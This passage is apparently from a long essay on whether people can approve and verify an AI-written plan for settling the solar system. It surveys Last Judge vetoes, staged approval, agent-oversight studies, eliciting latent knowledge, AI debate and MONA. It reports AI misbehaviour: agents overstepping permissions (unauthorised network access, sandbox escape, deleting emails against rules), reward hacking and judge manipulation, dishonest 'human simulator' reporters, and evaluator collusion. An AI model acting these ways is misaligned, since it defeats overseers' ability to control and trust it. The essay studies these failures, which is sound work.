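Yudkowsky had considered a harder case in 2004. An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would act on its own and might never stop. He asked whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably setting the AI in motion. They could look themselves or appoint a Last Judge, someone they chose for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look once and answer only yes or no.

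The judge's answer is short because a longer one would give the judge too much power. Judges who could send back comments could keep asking for changes until the future suited them, and everyone else's wishes would no longer matter. Yudkowsky's rule was "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would not even write a bill of rights into the AI, because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

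A judge who can only veto plans can still gain control over the future by vetoing repeatedly. If the judge rejects one procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, the programmers may try another, and choosing among n procedures gives the judge log₂ n bits of influence over the future. Yudkowsky thought three attempts, or about 1.6 bits, were acceptable, but he was very reluctant to allow sixteen, or 4 bits. A judge who could keep rejecting procedures until the millionth would have about 20 bits and would in effect be choosing the future.

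Yudkowsky's main worry was that the judge would reject a good future. If people from 1800 saw the America of 2000, the abolitionists among them would be glad that slavery was gone. But even most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led to this. Yudkowsky concluded that something about a much better future is guaranteed to horrify us, and asked whether people from the past should have a veto over the future.

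If nearly every good future contains something that would appal us, and every bad one does too, then horror is weak evidence that a future is bad. A judge has to find out why the appalling thing is happening. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, humanity's extrapolated wishes allow infants to develop into strange new minds instead of human adults. The judge sees weeping parents, reads wise philosophical justifications, and has to decide whether to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he also didn't expect to get ten such questions right.

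The example is hard to reconcile with another of his suggestions. He guessed that an AI following CEV would harm people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophies. If that applied to the judge too, the judge would see the weeping parents without the justifications, and would be asked to approve something they could not understand. Presumably he would have made an exception for the judge.

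Yudkowsky also wrote that saying no at any time before the final start would leave humanity no worse off. This seems right if nothing else is happening, but it is less clear if a rival is about to start a worse AI, or if millions of people are dying of diseases that the AI could cure. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He expected a future theory of safe AI to determine how much checking was enough and whether it had to include a judge. He thought a judge would be hard to set up safely, partly because the people in charge might be tempted to meddle with the result.

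### When the judge shares the designers' mistake

A judge may miss a flaw for the same reason that the designers did. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* develops this objection for a version in which the judge is an idealised person too. In its example, the designers extrapolate a man called Steve and give the extrapolated version an off switch. But their method rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is, which nobody has thought to examine, so it produces a very intelligent being that comes from Steve's neurons but isn't really Steve.

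This being understands exactly what went wrong, but it lets the launch go ahead because it knows it isn't human and feels uncomfortable about overruling a project that humans started. Steve wouldn't stop the launch either, because he would not have joined the project if he had seen the problem. The AI has no reason to object, since its goal comes from the faulty definitions.

Designers might try to prevent this by requiring the judge to endorse the method that produced it. According to the same essay, this could make things worse, because the requirement favours judges who can't see what is wrong with the method. If the AI's goal rests on the same false assumption as the method, those judges will tend to miss the error there too.

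A living judge, as in the 2004 proposal, avoids errors in extrapolation but can still share the designers' assumptions. Suppose the designers overlook a fatal flaw in 10% of projects. A judge who independently misses one flaw in ten would cut the risk to 1%. But if the judge thinks as the designers do, and so misses half of the flaws they overlook plus one in ten of the rest, the risk falls only to 5.5%. The veto's value therefore depends heavily on who the judge is.

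A veto would still catch many accidents. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces, and people could reject that outcome without a theory of mind. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* accepts that a judge might prevent such failures and reject some bad goals. It compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is dangerous only to drivers who believe it makes crashes harmless. Having a judge may lead a team to launch an AI that it would otherwise not have launched.

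People may also remove a judge that keeps refusing. If an off switch repeatedly stops a launch, a careful team could reasonably conclude that the switch is broken. If a rival were close to launching something worse, the team might disable the switch and go ahead. The judge would then have been free to refuse only until its refusals became inconvenient to the team.

### One final veto or staged approval

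Yudkowsky's judge gives a single answer because the AI he had in mind would start only once. The settlement plan allows more options because its first irreversible step comes in year 12. People could vote once, either today or in year 12, or they could use staged approval, consenting to one step at a time and deciding again before each irreversible step.

Voting in year 12 is clearly better than voting only today, because by then people will know which of the plan's early predictions came true. If the first pilot collector cost four times the plan's estimate, they will have a reason to doubt its figures for year 150. But a single vote in year 12 still commits them to everything that follows. Under staged approval, they might allow 1,000 digital minds in year 12, a million in year 25 and the rest only after that. If the minds turned out to suffer in a way nobody foresaw, 1,000 of them would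 be suffering instead of 10 billion.

Staged approval makes it more likely that people will abandon a good plan. Suppose approvers have a 5% chance of stopping a good plan by mistake at each of 20 stages. The chance that the plan survives all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, compared with 95% for a single vote. The loss is much smaller if a no only delays the plan while the planner revises the next stage.

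But allowing revisions gives the approver more power. If a no always ends the plan, 20 votes can lead to only 21 outcomes, because the plan either stops at one of the 20 stages or runs to the end. That is about 4.4 bits of influence. If each no instead produces a different version of the stage, which then goes ahead, there are up to 2^20 possible histories, or about a million. Yudkowsky wanted to forbid this kind of steering, but he had a small group of programmers in mind. Steering seems much less objectionable if it comes from the people who will live under the plan.

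A sequence of small decisions can also lead people to an outcome they would never have agreed to. If each stage rules out a tenth of the remaining alternatives, hardly anybody will object to any single stage, but after 20 stages only about 12% are left. Besides the next step, each preview should therefore show what people have already committed to and where the rest of the plan leads.

Somebody must also identify which steps are irreversible. The plan's author may say the first one comes in year 12, but if the last engineers who can run the old power stations retire in year 9, people will have lost much of their choice by then. It would be worth having someone independent search for such steps before anyone approves the first stage. With that search done, staged approval looks better than a single veto for almost any plan that can be divided into stages. A single veto is still useful for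 an AI that nobody can stop once it has started.

### How people approve agents' plans today

Companies already use a form of staged approval for AI agents, though the stages last minutes instead of decades. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the practice in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Under their tenth principle, human oversight, agents take too many actions for people to approve each one, so people should make decisions at points set in advance, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

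A framework from Singapore's government lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before an action with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. Other systems let the user approve, reject or edit a proposed action.

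The step in year 12 would set off at least two of the four triggers, but none would obviously catch thousands of small, reversible decisions that together amount to a world plan. Bengio and colleagues also limit their advice to agents that are misused, hijacked or faulty, and set aside agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal.

Even at this scale, people tend to review less carefully over time. According to the same report, Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation requests that they agree without looking. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Anthropic's measurements of its own agents are more encouraging. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupt more often, and the agents stop to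 ask more often as tasks get more complex. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work, which is reasonable as long as they can interrupt before anything irreversible happens.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review an agent's plan. The study gave 248 people six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent running on GPT-3.5, a model far behind today's, wrote a step-by-step plan for each errand. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran, some could check and change each action as it ran, some could do both and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

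Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted each of the flawed ones. A flawed plan sometimes worked anyway, which makes these figures less worrying. For example, the agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs. The currency errand is the clearest case of misplaced trust. Its plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent left one out, and no run with the unedited plan succeeded. Yet 80 to 89% of the people who couldn't edit that plan said they trusted it.

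Giving people more control helped surprisingly little. When they could edit the currency plan, 10 to 13% of runs succeeded. On the three errands whose plans were already correct, editing lowered the plans' average quality from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Checking each action was more useful for the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Even there, having a person approve every step raised success from 3–6% to only 22–23%. Across all six errands, people who controlled both the plan and the actions succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent alone, and they found the work more demanding.

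The participants earned a bonus of only five pence for each good plan and each correct result, and the money they moved wasn't real. People would surely check a plan for the solar system more carefully. But the flaw in the currency plan was visible on the screen, in a single step of a short list.

Some of the difficulty starts before there is a plan to approve, because people often don't know exactly what they want until they see a wrong version of it. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. They gave the colleague the purpose and left the route open (the compass), but gave the AI detailed instructions and compulsory pauses (the railway tracks) because they expected it to take a request literally and miss the intent. One participant assumed that an AI would "just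 steamroll right ahead" and asked how to make it stop.

The same professionals also wanted the AI to question unclear goals before it began. Petridis and colleagues suggest that it should produce a rough draft so that users can find out what they want, do a quick test run from start to finish to reveal hidden obstacles, and then check in at sensible moments. No agent carried out any of the projects, so the study is evidence of what people would like, but not that it works. Rough drafts and check-ins would suit a world plan well, but nobody can do a test run of one from start to finish.

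### Whether agents keep to what people approved

Even if the approver does everything right, the agent may later depart from the approved plan. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, studied one way this happens without any attack or ill will. A user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and tells it never to delete an email without permission. The agent obeys at first, but when the user asks it to carry on tidying after a long conversation about other things, it starts deleting emails without asking.

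The test used 103 scenarios, each in four versions. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in about 1% of cases when the current request repeated the rule, and in 12.4% when the rule appeared only far back in a long conversation. In 11.5% of matched pairs, the model followed the rule when it was repeated but broke it when it appeared only far back. Four other large models did so in 7 to 9% of pairs, and a small model did so in 28%.

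Shen and colleagues also work out how such risks build up. If the chance of a breach at each opportunity is at least ε, however safely things have gone so far, the chance of at least one breach in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With one opportunity a year and ε = 1%, that is about 87% over 200 years. A long plan is safe only if the risk keeps falling quickly. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. They propose storing the user's rules outside the conversation, bringing the relevant ones back when a task resumes, and having a separate program check each action before it takes effect. In their tests, this eliminated the failure for GPT-5.5.

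An agent can also depart from a plan by making choices that the plan didn't cover. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find important choices of this kind in software projects. For one test, they changed five documented behaviours in each project in ways that the existing automatic checks couldn't detect. For example, a program might start to accept answers with a similar meaning where the documentation required an exact match, which would change the meaning of every score.

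Another test used 100 real working sessions in which a user had later objected to something. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked. The best of eight models scored only about 0.52 out of 1 at this. Sun and colleagues improved most results by grouping the evidence, so that each request appeared beside the agent's action and its reply. They measured how well monitors find unreported choices, not how often agents make them, so the scores don't measure how honest agents are. But the scores suggest that a user who reads only the agent's final report could easily miss an important decision.

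Agents sometimes go beyond their permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The organisations had not approved anything, and Anthropic found the incidents only when it later reviewed transcripts of its tests. In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

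### What short tasks can show about a 200-year plan

Experiments with errands and inboxes show that people trust plausible plans with visible flaws, and that agents lose track of conditions they followed earlier. Both failures have more chances to occur in a longer plan. But the percentages from these experiments don't carry over to a world plan, because its approvers would have years, expert staff and AI assistants, whereas the participants in He and colleagues' experiment had about half an hour for all six errands.

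The experiments also had answer keys. He and colleagues compared each run with a list of correct actions, and Sun and colleagues knew what the user later objected to. Nobody has an answer key for year 150 of the plan. Researchers could get somewhat closer with projects that last a year or two, contain secretly planted flaws and have approvers decide in stages. A pilot settlement in orbit could test some of the plan's engineering and procedures for saying no.

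A participant who rejects a flight booking in an experiment loses five pence at most, but an approver who refused in year 12 would be throwing away 12 years of other people's work, perhaps while a rival was building its own collectors. Large public projects, such as dams and nuclear power stations, are probably better evidence about how people make that kind of decision than any study of AI agents, because governments have had to decide whether to abandon such projects after spending billions.

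In all these studies, one person sets the conditions, gives permission and sees the result. By year 150 of the settlement, everybody who approved the first stage will probably be dead. Their successors will have grown up under the plan and may not know which conditions the first approvers set, or why. Keeping the rules outside the conversation and checking every action against them worked for an inbox, and constitutions and courts do something similar for countries. But a court can reinterpret a rule when the people who wrote it are no longer there to object, and no test on a language model lasts long enough to show how often that would happen.

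## Whether people can check a plan they could not have written

Approvers need to understand a plan, but nobody could have written the settlement plan's 40 million pages without AI. In *Safe plan identification and verification*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes what would have to go right for an AI, like one of Bostrom's genies, that does limited jobs for a user. The AI has to use the user's examples, instructions and answers to its questions to recognise outcomes in which the job is done, and to find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable.

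If an AI wrote an excellent settlement plan but people couldn't tell it from a disastrous one, they would be right to refuse it, even though they would lose everything it offered.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes to work out by hand which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to give 8,633, but they could confirm in less than a minute that 89 and 97 do. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and most believe some of these problems take vastly longer to solve than to check. If plans were like this, people could safely let an AI write them and then check them themselves.

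Factoring is easy to check because success has an exact definition, and a program can test whether 89 × 97 equals 8,633. A plan for the solar system has no agreed formal definition of success, so a program can't test whether a society in year 150 is a good one.

A plan can be hard to check even when success is defined exactly. The rules of chess define winning exactly, but a short list of moves usually won't prove that White can force a win from a certain position, because White needs a reply to everything Black might do. A plan for society is closer to chess than to factoring a number, since it has to work however people and rival AIs respond, and whatever the solar weather.

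Checking a plan page by page can also miss problems with the plan as a whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI models that use shortcuts to reach correct answers to hard science questions. A model might find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, when the question was meant to test whether the model could do the analysis. Each step is correct, so a checker that looks for faulty steps has nothing to find. When the researchers used such a checker to detect shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. AI judges that looked at the whole solution tended to miss shortcuts in problems too hard for them to solve. Similarly, every page of the settlement plan could be correct while the plan as a whole did something nobody wanted, and the reviewers least able to write such a plan would probably be the least likely to notice.

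People rely on things they could not have made. A patient can choose a surgeon by survival rates without knowing any surgery, and scientists have tested AI designs for viruses and optical experiments before understanding them. But the settlement plan will run only once, so it can't have a track record like a surgeon's, which comes from many operations.

### What a computer-checked proof provides

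Mathematicians have recently had to decide how much to trust work they can't follow. When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with Claude, he published it only in Lean, where proofs are written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motives, so readers have to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the formal wording of the theorem.

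Such a proof can make people almost certain that a theorem is true without giving them any idea why. Mathematicians usually also want to understand a proof, so that they can say what would happen if one assumption changed, or use the same method on another problem.

For parts of a world plan, people might need only a certificate, such as a proof that the energy collectors will never collide, given their orbits and the laws of motion. The engineers don't have to know why the AI chose those orbits. But if two collectors fail in year 30, people who have only the certificate must go back to the AI, because they don't understand the arrangement well enough to work out what to do themselves.

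A certificate also covers only what somebody thought to write down. The proof about collisions would still be valid if the collectors blocked sunlight from reaching Earth.

### Too many pages and too many candidates

Reading the whole plan is feasible with enough reviewers. If 1,000 reviewers each read 300 pages a day, they would finish its 40 million pages in about 133 days, well before the first irreversible step in year 12.

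It is harder to find pages that are harmless alone but dangerous together. One page might specify that fuel be stored at a certain station, and another, 28 million pages later, that a thousand digital minds be moved there during repairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n pages, or about 8 × 10^14 for 40 million pages. If each reviewer compared 300 pairs a day, the same team would need more than 7 million years to compare them all.

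Most pages don't affect each other. If each page affected only 20 others, the team could compare all 400 million related pairs in under four years. But they would first have to know which pairs those were, and the AI that wrote the plan would presumably also have written any index they used to find them. Some dangers also arise only from three or more pages together, and there are about 10^22 sets of three.

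A different difficulty arises before anybody starts to read. The AI may have considered a great many plans and put forward the one that looked best. Suppose 1% of candidate plans are harmful, but look better to reviewers than every sound plan. If the AI picked a plan at random, the chance of a harmful one would be 1%. If it generates n plans and people take the best-looking, they get a harmful plan whenever there is at least one among the n. The chance of that is

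1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% for 100 plans and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The AI needn't intend to deceive anyone. A search for plans that look good will find the cases where people's judgment is wrong.

Better checking helps, but searching through more candidates cancels the gain. If reviewers learned to reject 99 of every 100 harmful plans, about 0.01% of the remaining candidates would be harmful. The chance of ending up with a harmful plan would fall from 63% to 1% with 100 candidates, but it would return to 63% with 10,000. An AI can probably increase the number of candidates much faster than people can improve their judgment.

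These figures assume that harmful plans always look better than sound ones. If they looked no better, the risk would stay at 1% however many plans the AI considered. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Even if harmful plans always look better, people could reduce the risk by choosing at random from the best-looking tenth of a large set. That tenth would contain all the harmful plans, so the risk would be 10%, which is still bad but far better than near certainty. However, people would usually miss the best plan.

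### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example of how a plan could fool the people who check it. An AI guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show. Another part searches for sequences whose predicted video people like. Most of the sequences are too complicated to follow, but anyone can watch the video and see whether it still shows the diamond.

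Some sequences end with the video showing a diamond that is no longer in the vault. A thief may have left a fake, or the AI may have tampered with the camera. People score only the video, so the search doesn't penalize these sequences. More cameras would help at first, but a sufficiently capable AI might find a sequence that produces false video on all of them. A preview of the settlement has the same weakness. If it shows that 98% of people report being happy in year 80, that figure is a prediction of survey answers, which may not reflect whether people are happy.

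The predictor must in some sense have represented the theft to predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask how to train a "reporter", an extra part that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious method is to train it on simple cases, where people know the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in hard ones.

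Two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers in simple cases, but after a theft that no person could detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and if the trainers make a mistake, the data favour the human simulator because it gives the same wrong answer.

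Christiano and colleagues proposed improving the training data by having a person operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person might think of, and the operator exploits one. An ordinary observer may miss that flaw, so a reporter that simulates that observer would give the wrong answer and be penalized in training. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws would do well in training. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows.

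AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but this could take too many resources. Training an AI to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold as they do, and the vault's AI might similarly know things that people don't have the resources to learn. More speculatively, people could adopt whatever picture of the world makes the best predictions, but that picture might contain nothing they could recognise as a diamond.

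This test is deliberately strict, rejecting any method that could fail in even one plausible case. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought they might make significant progress within a year. Nobody has found a general solution since, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why. The paper calls an agent honest if it reports its own best guess. It proves that if the people or systems grading the agent's answers make mistakes the agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible in training will be dishonest, because it will predict the grader. Even if the grading is perfect during training, the training may still produce an agent that predicts the grader if the grader would make mistakes in some other situation and the training does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well.

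The theorem about perfect grading shows only that training *may* fail, not how likely failure is. Real training methods might favour honest agents, perhaps because translating directly is simpler than simulating a person. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same things, which avoids the problem of the missing diamond. The result concerns training that depends only on what the AI does, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings.

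Methods that examine a model's internal activity have had some success at finding what it hides. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to keep a secret and asked a weaker model to discover it. The weaker model succeeded significantly more often when it had information from tools that read this activity. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes, which are simple measurements of internal activity, can catch some deception that doesn't show in a model's answers. But the researchers in the first study had chosen the secret, so they could tell when a tool was right. Nobody could check a tool that way for a fact about year 80 that only the AI knows.

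### Debate between AIs

Reviewers could also use a second AI to look for what the first left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Each gets a reward for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. Suppose one AI defends the settlement plan and its opponent claims to know of a dangerous page. The opponent says which half of the plan contains the page, then which quarter, and so on. After 26 steps, the search has narrowed from 40 million pages to one, which the judge reads. If the danger comes from a pair of pages, the opponent needs about 50 steps to pick out one of the 8 × 10^14 possible pairs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies mathematically how much of a debate's transcript a judge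 has to inspect to reach the right answer, and finds that very little is enough.

Debate saves the judge work only if the opponent knows where the flaw is. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard claims. Both sides may know that at least one claim is false, but neither can find out which without an impossible amount of work. This had happened in experiments by 2020, although nobody set out to cause it.

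*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with hidden flaws in arguments. One AI, Alice, breaks her argument into claims. The other, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she has no reliable way to show that any particular one is unreasonable. Bob needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

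Honest arguments can lose under these rules. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. Long plans are likely to have trouble meeting this condition. The plan with 1,000 interactions had a 37% chance of working when each was 99.9% likely to go as predicted. At 99.8% each, its chance would be about 14%. When no stable argument exists, the rules reject the plan even if it is sound. Rejecting a sound plan is safer than approving a bad one, but the rules might exclude most world plans.

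Experiments with human judges have given modest results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The judges had to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser that sometimes argued for the true statement and sometimes for the false one didn't help. Groups of judges did better, reaching 65.3% when their votes were weighted.

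A coin toss would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is far below what anybody should want before an irreversible step. Replacing the human judges with weaker AIs does not reliably fix this. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%.

Good rhetoric can also win debates for the wrong side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgments towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. Liu and colleagues used only tricks that had already swayed at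 least one AI judge, so a randomly chosen trick might have a smaller effect. An AI trained to win debates would probably find more effective tricks than the ones tested.

Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for judging one finished plan. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a model to solve maths problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at about 75%, against 73% without the critic and 77% when the team used the correct answers for training. But a critic with no length limit won nearly every debate by overwhelming the judge with text. The team had to limit it to 150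 words, which also restricted what an honest critic could explain.

Earlier results on debate were mixed, partly, it seems, because some judges could read the text under discussion and others couldn't. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate often beat a single adviser when the judge couldn't read the text, but its advantage shrank when the judge could. So some of the benefit may come from finding the relevant passage rather than from reasoning about it better. That would still help people judge a plan nobody can read in full.

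Even an honest debate may leave out what matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that AIs can follow the rules and tell the truth while pursuing hidden aims by choosing what to disclose. Christiano and his co-authors doubted in 2021 that debate could solve the SmartVault problem even if everything else about it worked, since debaters can use only knowledge they can explain to the judge with reasonable effort. Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions with known answers. The question of whether there should be 10 billion new minds has no known answer, though debate could help settle many of the factual questions it depends on.

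### Separate AIs for proposing and evaluating

In debate, two AIs argue against each other over one answer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests a broader division of labour. He argues that advanced AI can be many services, each with a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own long-range aims. For the settlement, one system would propose designs, another would estimate their costs and risks, and a third would search for faults. People would then choose among the designs.

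Separating the planner from the evaluator matters because of what each is rewarded for. If an AI scores well when its advice leads to good results, it may learn to manipulate people into taking that advice. Drexler argues that an AI can instead be scored only on its estimates of how each option would turn out *if* people chose it. It would then gain nothing by manipulating their choice. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to an AI that only displays plans, such as the one that told a patient he was certain to die. With separate systems, a plan also has to look good to an evaluator that didn't produce it.

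The system that proposes plans and the system that judges them might cooperate against their users. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. Builders could, for instance, train the evaluators separately, prevent them from exchanging messages, and reward them for exposing faults. Others expect that sufficiently intelligent systems would find ways to coordinate anyway, especially if there were only two of them. There is little evidence either way for AIs much more capable than today's.

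AI evaluators can make the same mistakes without colluding. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a British safety simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those that contained a violation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Using models from different companies should help, but people must then decide which verdict to accept when the models disagree. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that when three AI judges checked 300 solutions for shortcuts, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% and mostly agreed on which ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Gemini and Claude may have agreed because both were right or because both missed the same shortcuts.

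Drexler claims only that services would make advanced AI easier to control. He also expects that competition might reward systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. For a world plan, people would also need a service to evaluate the combined result of all the limited tasks.

### Proofs against a world model

A more ambitious idea is to require the kind of certificate for a plan that Lean gives for a theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes how this might work with a mathematical model of the world and a safety specification, which states what must not happen. A verifier then produces a proof or comparable assurance that the AI will satisfy the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of less than one in a million that any collector falls to Earth.

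The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should overestimate the danger. The specification could just rule out a list of serious harms and require a basic minimum, such as enough food and power for everybody, which is much easier than defining a good future or writing down all human values. People don't have to trust the AI that searches for the proof, because the verifier checks any proof it finds.

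When the paper appeared, Dalrymple was already directing Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that aims to put this approach into practice. The mathematics has become easier since 2024. Now that an AI can help prove a conjecture that had stood since 1859, finding proofs is less likely to hold the approach back. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in the world model and the specification.

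A guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose a proof shows that the settlement has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster if the model is correct, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The proof guarantees nothing if the model is wrong, so the overall chance of disaster could be as high as 0.9 × 0.1% + 10%, or about 10.1%. Proving a limit a thousand times lower would reduce this figure by less than 0.1 percentage points. The approach looks promising for collisions because physicists can model orbits extremely well, but nobody has a comparable model of how people will behave in year 150.

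The specification also has gaps. "No collector comes within 1,000 kilometres of another" is easy to formalise, but "no digital mind suffers" would require a definition of suffering that applies to machines. People must read the specification and decide whether it captures what they care about, which is hard even for a formal document of a few hundred lines. A powerful search for plans that satisfy it would tend to find ones that exploit its gaps, much as a search for good-looking plans tends to find ones that exploit flaws in human judgment. Reviewers can study a world model and a specification instead of 40 million pages, which is a much smaller task, but they still have to understand both.

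### Approval of single steps

The methods so far try to help people judge plans they wouldn't have thought of. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead suggests training AIs so that they don't learn such plans. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", resembles Christiano's earlier design in which an AI takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets credit for everything that follows from an action. It can therefore learn to take a harmless-looking step now that makes it easier to cheat later. In one test, a model wrote a set of checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, the reward for a step is

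r_I + r_A

where r_I is any immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. What actually happens later makes no difference to that reward, so the AI has no incentive to prepare a trick. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

In a small computer game, this worked well only when the overseer had perfect foresight. A program has to deliver a box while a camera watches, and it can cheat by blocking the camera to score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the original data that a program with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. One trained with MONA and the perfect overseer never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced that overseer with one that had learned from examples, the best program still never cheated, but it did the job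 only 11.9% of the time. These training runs were short, so more training might improve the result.

MONA doesn't stop an AI from taking one step that looks good but does harm, and that step could be an irreversible launch. MONA also excludes excellent plans that people can't appreciate. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss of such plans for future systems with abilities far beyond ours, but they don't recommend the method for today's systems.

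Staged approval, where people use the results of early steps to decide on later ones, is compatible with MONA if people use those results to decide whether the settlement should continue, but not to reward the AI for its earlier advice. In the MONA experiments, cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on how things had turned out. Keeping decisions about the settlement separate from rewards for the AI would be difficult over 200 years, because people naturally trust advisers more when their projects have gone well.

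### How far people can read an AI's reasoning

Many current safety measures rely on a person or another AI to look for bad intentions in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. For a world plan, that reasoning might show why the AI preferred one design to another, or that it noticed a danger and left it out of the preview.

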